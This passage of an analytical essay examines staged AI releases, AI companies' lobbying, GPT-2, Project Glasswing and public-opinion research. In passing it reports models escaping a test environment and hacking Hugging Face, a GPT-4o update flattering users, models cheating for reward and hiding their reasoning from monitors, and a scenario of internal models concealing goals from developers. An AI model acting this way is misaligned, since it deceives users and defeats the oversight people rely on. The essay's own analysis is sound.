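OpenAI began lobbying in Europe before ChatGPT existed. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. In 2022 the company repeatedly argued that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brings strict legal duties. In a white paper that September, it described its safeguards at length, then expressed concern that the proposed wording would classify all its general-purpose systems as high risk by default. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain that wording. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, then withdrew the warning.

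In this lobbying, OpenAI asked for rules that would fit its staged releases. It sought amendments that would let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons without first going through a possibly lengthy official assessment. At a meeting in March 2023, an OpenAI employee also told Commission officials that "learning by operating", the company's phrase for releasing models and adjusting them as people use them, was of great importance. The request about updates has a legitimate rationale, since a slow review can leave a known fault in place for months, but granting it would also protect the rapid pace of releases.

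*AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025) collects the main companies' positions up to September 2025, and they differed more than talk of "the industry" suggests.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Lobbied against | Not among those lobbying against | Lobbied against | Lobbied against |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
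| California's SB 53 (2025) | Opposed | Endorsed | No position listed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | For | Against | For, with a light federal framework | For |

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to write safety and security protocols, enforced partly by the state's attorney general. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's sponsor that it supported the aim of safe development but that frontier models should be regulated by the federal government. In DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, former employees say that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

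Anthropic at first did not support SB 1047 as written. After amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse its successor, SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. SB 53 was much lighter, and *AI companies' policy advocacy* concludes that Anthropic basically opposes rules that go beyond transparency. Anthropic's record is therefore consistent with wanting some regulation, but not strict regulation.

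OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 comes nearest to the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation, because it would have let a voluntary arrangement take the place of state law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had announced that it would sign the code.

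In 2026 OpenAI changed its position. Lehane explained the new strategy in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would help large states pass similar laws that amounted to a national standard. He said regulation was coming to those states anyway, and the open question was "what kind". He also thought a role for government would give the public confidence in AI. This is an unusually frank statement of motive from a company strategist, and it describes managing regulatory pressure by shaping the law, with no mention of the timing of releases.

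By June 2026, OpenAI supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill that also required outside audits (OpenAI, 2026). It wanted Congress to require federal testing of the most capable models, and then to override state laws on the same risks. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during development. A month earlier, OpenAI had learned that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nair (2026) reports that in September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments.

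OpenAI could have commercial reasons for the change. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that costly requirements could become a "moat" protecting established companies, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that small firms often cannot absorb such costs. Meanwhile, a political fund that OpenAI's Brockman helped finance worked against a supporter of regulation, spending well over $1 million to oppose the congressional candidacy of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

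In Axios' September 2026 article *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework. He blamed its failure to do so on the pace of the technology, saying people struggle to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. His explanation leaves out lobbying, including the industry's campaign to block state laws before any federal framework existed. If he is right that lawmakers cannot act because the technology keeps changing, iterative deployment may give them more models to react to without giving them the time to regulate that OpenAI promised in 2023.

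The lobbying record is good evidence that OpenAI often resisted particular binding rules while calling for regulation in general. But we can't infer much from it about why the company staged its releases, since a company can dislike a law and still believe that small steps are safer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico that OpenAI's state policy before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard". If he is right, it seems less likely that OpenAI was patiently using its release schedule to manage legislators. He had little reason to be generous to the company, which had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

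### Internal documents and former staff

There is no publicly known direct evidence, such as an internal message, a court exhibit or a former employee's account, that companies stage releases to avoid regulation. The closest evidence is in the Commission's documents, which show OpenAI citing its safety practices while arguing for lighter duties. But a Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff did not explicitly say in their first meeting that their precautions should earn them less stringent rules.

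People who have worked at OpenAI have mostly worried about money and speed rather than a strategy to influence regulators. Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling very powerful AI, left in 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Achiam (2023), then an OpenAI employee, recalled opposing commercialisation in 2019 because he feared what the incentives would do to the company, although he had come to think Altman's safety record much better than the likely alternatives. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success. These concerns suggest that OpenAI releases models early because it wants to sell them, which would explain the timing without any plan to make legislators complacent.

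How much the missing document matters depends on how likely it was to surface. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that OpenAI deliberately staged releases to hold off regulation. If such a plan would have had a 40% chance of leaking by now, the absence of a leak should lower the estimate to about 20%:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20

If a plan would have had only a 10% chance of leaking, the estimate barely moves, to about 28%.

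The chance of a leak seems fairly high, because Altman told Fridman that OpenAI was bad at keeping secrets, and many of its safety staff have left, some of them angry and willing to talk. But there may be no document to leak. A few executives could prefer small releases partly because they cause less trouble in Washington, never write that down, and sincerely give safety as the reason.

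## What gradual release does for safety, and what it costs

How much staging improves safety depends largely on what people do between steps. The two best-documented cases are OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In both, we know much more about what people found than about how much harm they prevented.

### How staging could reduce harm

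The simplest benefit of gradual release is that the company has fewer users to watch. If fifty organisations have a model, the company can vet each one, hold it to a contract and investigate unusual use. If a fault appears, it affects few people, and the company can retrain the model, add a filter or cancel the wider release before millions depend on the model.

But a small release is also bad at revealing rare faults. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 conversations. A trial with 1,000 users who each have ten conversations a day would produce about one incident every ten days, so a three-month trial would probably reveal the fault. If the fault appears once in 100 million conversations, the same trial has less than a 1% chance of producing it, even though it would happen about ten times a day with 100 million users.

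Restricted release can also give defenders a head start. Software firms can use a model to look for flaws in their own code before attackers have an equally good tool. This works only if the firms repair the flaws, and their customers install the repairs, before attackers catch up.

The last benefit is time for society to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. It describes harm as a chain of events in which a company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does initial harm, and wider damage follows.

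Adaptation works on the last three links. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The manufacturer could make its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It could train staff to recognise the emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It could also keep some false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer (remedy).

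Bernardi and colleagues classify staged release as a way of controlling who gets a capability, not as adaptation, so at most it gives other people time to adapt. Some adaptation happens by itself, but they think it usually takes planning. For example, British pedestrian deaths on the roads fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians became more careful.

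The time gained by gradual release is also limited, because other developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

### The GPT-2 trial

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the larger versions wrote more coherently, and that OpenAI feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media.

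OpenAI used the nine months for research. In May it published samples of text from all four versions, so that outsiders could start building detectors for the largest model six months before its release. It also made research agreements with groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but only a few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, so OpenAI's public warning may have attracted some of the interest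 it was worried about.

Monitoring public forums couldn't show what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing in private. OpenAI did know that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The Middlebury group also showed that misuse was possible by training copies of GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The copies produced text consistent with each ideology.

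The results on detection were mixed. A simple detector for telling GPT-2's text from human writing was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection was easier when GPT-2 chose each word from only its 40 most likely candidates, with accuracy rising to 97% for the smallest version and 93% for the largest. OpenAI then built a stronger detector from another language model, RoBERTa, which was right about 95% of the time on the largest version.

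Even 95% accuracy may not be enough for a large website. If 1% of posts are machine-written and the detector is 95% accurate on both kinds of post, then out of 10,000 posts it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. About five in six flags would be false.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from the larger versions worked well on text from the smaller ones, but those trained on the smaller versions did worse on the larger ones. This is a problem for staged release, which relies on lessons from a weaker model applying to a stronger one. OpenAI's early publication of text from the largest version was probably more useful to defenders than its early release of the smallest version.

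At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed fake news written by GPT-2. They had the model continue a real New York Times article and picked the most readable results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to real New York Times articles. A second study, which didn't hand-pick the stories, found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Some readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. By this measure, waiting the last three months to release the largest version gave readers little extra protection.

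OpenAI found minimal evidence that GPT-2 was misused, but that doesn't show that staged release prevented misuse. GPT-2 may not have been very useful to criminals. That is plausible, since Solaiman and colleagues say that getting consistently convincing messages out of it still took significant human oversight. To tell which explanation was right, OpenAI would have needed to compare GPT-2 with a similar model released all at once. OpenAI also didn't fully control the delay, because students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University separately replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published a similar model.

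### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, is a much larger test of giving defenders a head start. Twelve companies joined at first, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). By 22 May there were about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

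Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

The Mozilla figure is unusually good evidence because it covers repairs as well as discoveries. For most partners, Anthropic gave only totals. It had a fair reason to withhold details, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but as a result outsiders could not check the 10,000 figure or tell how many of those flaws the partners had fixed.

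The record is fuller for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the counts of reports and patches from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
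| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found. They also mostly measure Anthropic's own use of its models, which it could have continued without sharing Mythos Preview with anyone. So the best-documented part of Glasswing provides little evidence about the benefit of giving partners access.

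The pace of repairs depends on human work. One of six outside security firms usually reproduces each flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and judged 94% of them real. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without this check. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down in May.

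Companies repairing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is over three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of by November. The comparison isn't clean, because the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but it suggests that a good model available to many people can repair more software than a better one restricted to a few. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards getting them fixed.

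Outside assessments have been harsher. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421.

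Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity repeated the exercise in November. The ledger then had 217 fixed flaws, 1,654 duplicates and 419 reports that Anthropic had withdrawn. He questioned how Anthropic's figure of 94% real flaws accounted for the duplicates and withdrawn reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, had received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

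Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and he accepts that AI is valuable for finding them. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project a "fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. But he doesn't offer a comparison, and Mozilla's results count against that claim.

It is unclear whether the head start prevented attacks. Patrick Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not grow year on year in the first half of 2026, although the number of known flaws rose sharply. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) puts the number of new flaws that year at roughly 95,000, of which around 200 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Restricting Mythos Preview may have helped keep the number of exploited flaws low.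 Attackers may also have already had all the flaws they needed and had little interest in most of the ones Glasswing found.

The head start may not be long either. The developers of OpenSSH, software for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen AI tools find a security bug that another researcher then found independently. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers presumably can too, and each month it takes to patch a reported flaw uses up some of the head start.

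### A fault that a small trial missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a review published in May, the company reported that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

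OpenAI did stage this update, in that a few people used it before everyone else. The trial failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. More users of the same kind might not have helped. After the full release, people could compare conversations in public and see that the model was praising everyone, which is hard for one user to notice. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could then remove the fault quickly, though only after a very large number of people had used it.

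### When staging adds little

Stein-Perlman argues that staging adds little if a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, or if a company's other safeguards are good. The first point seems right about any single upgrade, because restricting a new model for a month can't prevent much if the public already has one that is nearly as dangerous. For example, the last step in GPT-2's release barely changed how credible readers found its stories.

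Small upgrades can still add up to a large change. When upgrades are frequent and small, people can learn from each one, so the company has less need to restrict each release. That reasoning doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, which was not a small step.

The second point depends on how reliable the safeguards are. Bernardi and colleagues note that people can get around many of them with carefully worded requests, or remove them cheaply if they have the weights. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview. If that was true, staged release protected against misuse in a way that other safeguards couldn't. Staging becomes less useful as those safeguards improve, which is a reason to treat restricted release as temporary.

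### The formal case for going slowly

The economic model of Acemoglu and Lensman shows when slow adoption pays. A planner acting for society decides, sector by sector, when the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be seriously harmful, and nobody knows at the start. The model assumes that:

- If the technology is harmful, this comes to light at a random time, and every quiet year makes harm less likely.
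- People learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology.
- The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability and, in the main version, exceeds its benefits.
- Some sectors that have already switched can't switch back.
- The planner cares only about averages and has no special dislike of risk.

A sector should switch once

extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if stuck

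Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the yearly rate at which harm would come to light if the technology is harmful, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output the sector gives up by leaving the old technology. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

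For an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of harm, an average of 20 years before it would appear, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula then gives these results, as long as no harm has appeared:

| Year | Probability of harm | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
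|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

After the first couple of decades, the faster-improving technology spreads more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when future gains are growing quickly. If the damages are small, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

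A tax could stop private firms from adopting the technology too early. Alternatively, the government could run what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors adopt it freely and makes high-risk ones wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is about industries adopting a technology, so it supports staged release only by analogy. Glasswing reversed the sandbox's order by starting with users who maintained some of the world's most critical software. That can still make sense, because the planner in their model worries about harm in the sector that uses the technology, whereas Anthropic was worried about attackers using its AI model against everyone else.

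The assumption about learning, which Gans calls "lab learning", matters most. Gans instead supposes that people discover harm by using the technology. In an invented example that follows his model, a technology yields benefits of 1 in each of two periods. It has a 45% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 3 in each period. A benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 as much. Adopting the technology everywhere loses 0.35 on average in the first period (1 − 0.45 × 3), but reveals whether it is harmful. If society can then stop using a harmful technology, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.50. The total is positive, so society should adopt the technology even though it expects a loss in the first period.

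If society can't stop, the second period is also a loss on average and full adoption is a mistake. Gans finds that partial adoption, which is closer to a staged release, can then be best. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits his first case, because wide use revealed the fault and OpenAI could withdraw it. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals fits the second, because withdrawing it doesn't undo the attacks.

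### The cost of holding models back

While a company delays a release, it usually keeps using the model and working on the next one. If its models gain one unit of capability a month, a six-month delay leaves the public six units behind. If AI speeds up the company's research and the gain rises to three units a month, the same delay leaves the public 18 units behind. Officials who judge AI by the models they can use would then be making rules for models the company has far surpassed.

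*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this gap is dangerous because companies may use their internal models to automate AI research. If such a model secretly has goals that its developers never intended, it could pass them on to the more capable model it helps to build. By the time the company tests that successor for public release, it may be able to hide its goals or influence the decision, so a safety check at that point comes too late. The essay therefore recommends not delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Wide release also spreads power more evenly and gives outside researchers better models to study.

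The author acknowledges several counterarguments. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and the trade-off may be real for a model that could help make biological weapons. Public release also lets rivals use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its output, which speeds up the race. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside but guesses that the benefits outweigh it, and would have released Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic trained it. How convincing this is depends largely on which danger seems more urgent. Someone who mainly fears cyberattacks next year has good reason to accept a larger gap.

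*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. A mathematician at Anthropic had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

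The sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on tests, also makes it better at cheating to get the reward. The most advanced models also increasingly hide their reasoning or describe it misleadingly, so the people monitoring them learn less. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous and not a random sample, so the report shows that the doubts were serious but not how many employees shared them.

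A model like this would never reach the full release that normally ends a staged rollout. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes one option under discussion, in which companies would offer limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics without releasing the full model. That would keep some of the benefits, but outsiders would have little chance to test the model itself, and the gap in access between them and the companies would become permanent.

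Withholding models from release wouldn't remove the danger, because unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that, once models can do most AI research, companies should release each one publicly before using it for that research. Some of the worried employees would instead never release the best models. But the worried employees share the view that much of the risk arises while a company is training a model and using it in-house, before any decision about release.

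## What experiments and surveys show about public reaction

Unlike people inside AI companies, voters and most legislators can react only to what a company releases or announces, so the effect of staged release on regulatory pressure depends partly on how they respond.

Evidence on public reaction comes from experiments and opinion surveys. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign what participants read, so they can tell what caused a change, but participants are usually reading a short text about an artificial situation. Surveys record what people think after real events, but can't separate the effect of a model release from that of everything else that happened that month.

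### Voluntary restraint and demand for laws

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* is still the most direct test of pre-emptive self-regulation. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran separate experiments about environmental regulation with voters, activists (with help from Audubon, a bird-conservation organisation) and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict rules in all three groups. The result for officials is especially useful because a poll of the public can't show what the people who write the rules would do.

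The effect was strongest when a whole industry took part, so a company acting alone, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview, should reduce the demand for rules less than an industry-wide agreement would. The effect should also be smaller in AI because a voluntary pollution programme does part of what a pollution law would do, whereas restricting a model for a few weeks provides none of the written safety plans, disclosure or audits that proposed AI laws mostly require.

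Other experiments point the opposite way. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* tested two rival predictions about how people react when companies announce that they have changed their practices. People might think the companies have dealt with the problem and lose interest in a law, or they might realise that it is serious enough to need one. In two studies, such announcements could increase support for laws requiring the same practices, although the effect depended on people's political orientation.

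The two sets of results may be compatible. Malhotra and his colleagues compared modest voluntary programmes with much stricter rules, while the later studies asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies already did. If both results carry over to AI, a restricted release could increase support for a law that makes all companies restrict dangerous models, but reduce support for a ban on building them. A poll that asked only whether people want "more regulation" would not separate these two effects.

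### Gradual change and sudden change

Climate researchers have studied whether people overlook slow change. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people a graph about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, while others saw only whether the town's lake froze each year. They matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

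People who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The lake group even thought the temperature had risen more, though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The effect appeared again in a replication with 440 people, in another with 301 people where the temperature graph included a trend line, and in a further experiment with 247 people that used real lake and temperature records.

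Liu and her colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of sudden change. Neither the lake graphs nor the temperature graphs in a follow-up with 398 people contained a sudden shift, but 73% of those who saw a lake graph said the pattern had shifted at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The researchers' statistical model of an ideal observer produced a similar error. It treated a slow rise in temperature partly as ordinary variation, but tended to classify a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones as a change in the odds of freezing.

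This experiment varied how people saw gradual change but did not compare it with sudden change, so it doesn't show whether releasing AI in small steps calms people. It does suggest that how a company describes its progress matters. If a company reports that a test score has risen from 61 to 64, the improvement looks like part of a slow trend, but the same improvement may look like a sudden shift if the company reports that the new model can break into a computer system and the old one couldn't. A restricted release may also make progress seem more abrupt than it was, because the public either can or can't use the model.

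Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied how people outside the laboratory get used to change. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the county's temperatures in earlier years.

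People posted more about unusual temperatures, but less so if they had experienced similar temperatures in recent years. After more than five straight years of unusual cold in a county, the cold no longer attracted extra comment. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather two to eight years earlier. But even after five to ten years of exposure, extreme temperatures still made their posts on other subjects more negative. Moore and her colleagues conclude that people stopped finding the weather remarkable but did not get better at coping with it.

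If people react to AI in the same way, public discussion of new models could fall while people still disliked what AI was doing to their work or schools. A politician who raised the subject could then find plenty of support.

The speed of adjustment is harder to apply to AI. In the earlier made-up example of monthly releases, people who got used to a tenth of the gap each month became alarmed in month 7. If they instead adjusted over about five years, they would get used to roughly a sixtieth of the gap each month and become alarmed in month 6, the same month as people who never adjusted. Releasing in small steps would then do almost nothing to delay alarm. But a particular week of winter comes only once a year, so people experience unusual cold in that week just five times in five years. If the number of repetitions matters more than the time that passes, people could get used to AI upgrades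 within months.

### Experiments about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether alarming news about AI changes what people believe. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not style.

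The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Worry about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the third.

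These results count against one part of Kayser-Bril's argument that AI companies protect themselves by filling public debate with future dangers. Individuals seem able to worry about present and future dangers at once. The experiments didn't test whether discussion of future dangers crowds out other subjects in a legislature, where time is scarcer.

The results also suggest that announcing a restricted release could raise concern a little, since the company is in effect saying that its own model is dangerous. But the effect was small even though participants read five alarming headlines in a row, and the main results are about beliefs, which may not turn into demands for a law.

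In a larger experiment on politicians' attention, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The stories included Robert Williams's mistaken arrest because of facial recognition, according to The Living Library. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether the offices clicked on links to further material, or registered for a webinar and attended it.

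Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 3 offices in 100 would have responded to the plain email, about 4 would have responded to a story. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition.

Stories seem to get legislators' attention at least as well as technical information does. A restricted release is therefore less likely to pass unnoticed, because "too dangerous to sell" is a much better story than a rise in a test score. Engagement was also greater in states with less previous experience of AI policy. Legislators could be losing interest as they get used to the subject, but offices with little experience could equally have had more to learn from a webinar. In any case, clicking on a link is only weak evidence that a legislator would sponsor a bill.

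Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing public views of company self-regulation in AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether it was national or international. Varying these features independently let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

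People in seven countries were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Their preference for government over company control was only about a quarter as large. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI at work, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two.

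So people cared much more about what the rules were for than about who ran them. Pre-emptive self-regulation might therefore satisfy quite a few of them, if they believed the company's scheme would keep them safe. But the participants chose between two designs for a whole system of rules. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether hearing about a company's voluntary restraint makes people less interested in a law.

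### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment that varies how a company releases a model or how large a jump in capability the public sees, though such an experiment would not be especially hard to run.

Researchers could describe the same fictional model to all participants over six weeks, randomly varying whether it reaches the public in one general release, in six small upgrades, or through selected partners first. Half the general-release group and half the partner group would also read that the company considers the model dangerous. This would separate the effect of the restriction from that of the warning, which always occur together in real cases like Mythos Preview. Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants whether they support a specific bill, have them rank AI among other issues, and offer to send a message to their representative. They would repeat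 the questions a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

With five groups of about 1,600 people each, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between any two groups. It would need about 8,000 people in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. A smaller version with legislative staff would be harder to organise but more informative, since staff may already follow AI closely enough to understand the significance of a fictional upgrade.

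### Concern about AI since ChatGPT

Without that experiment, the best evidence about real releases comes from surveys that repeat the same question. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
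|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people hadn't tried it yet, so it roughly measures opinion before ChatGPT. By the following August, concern had risen by 14 points. Sampling error can't explain a rise that large, but the survey can't show how much of it was due to ChatGPT. GPT-4's release and Altman's Senate testimony also came during those months.

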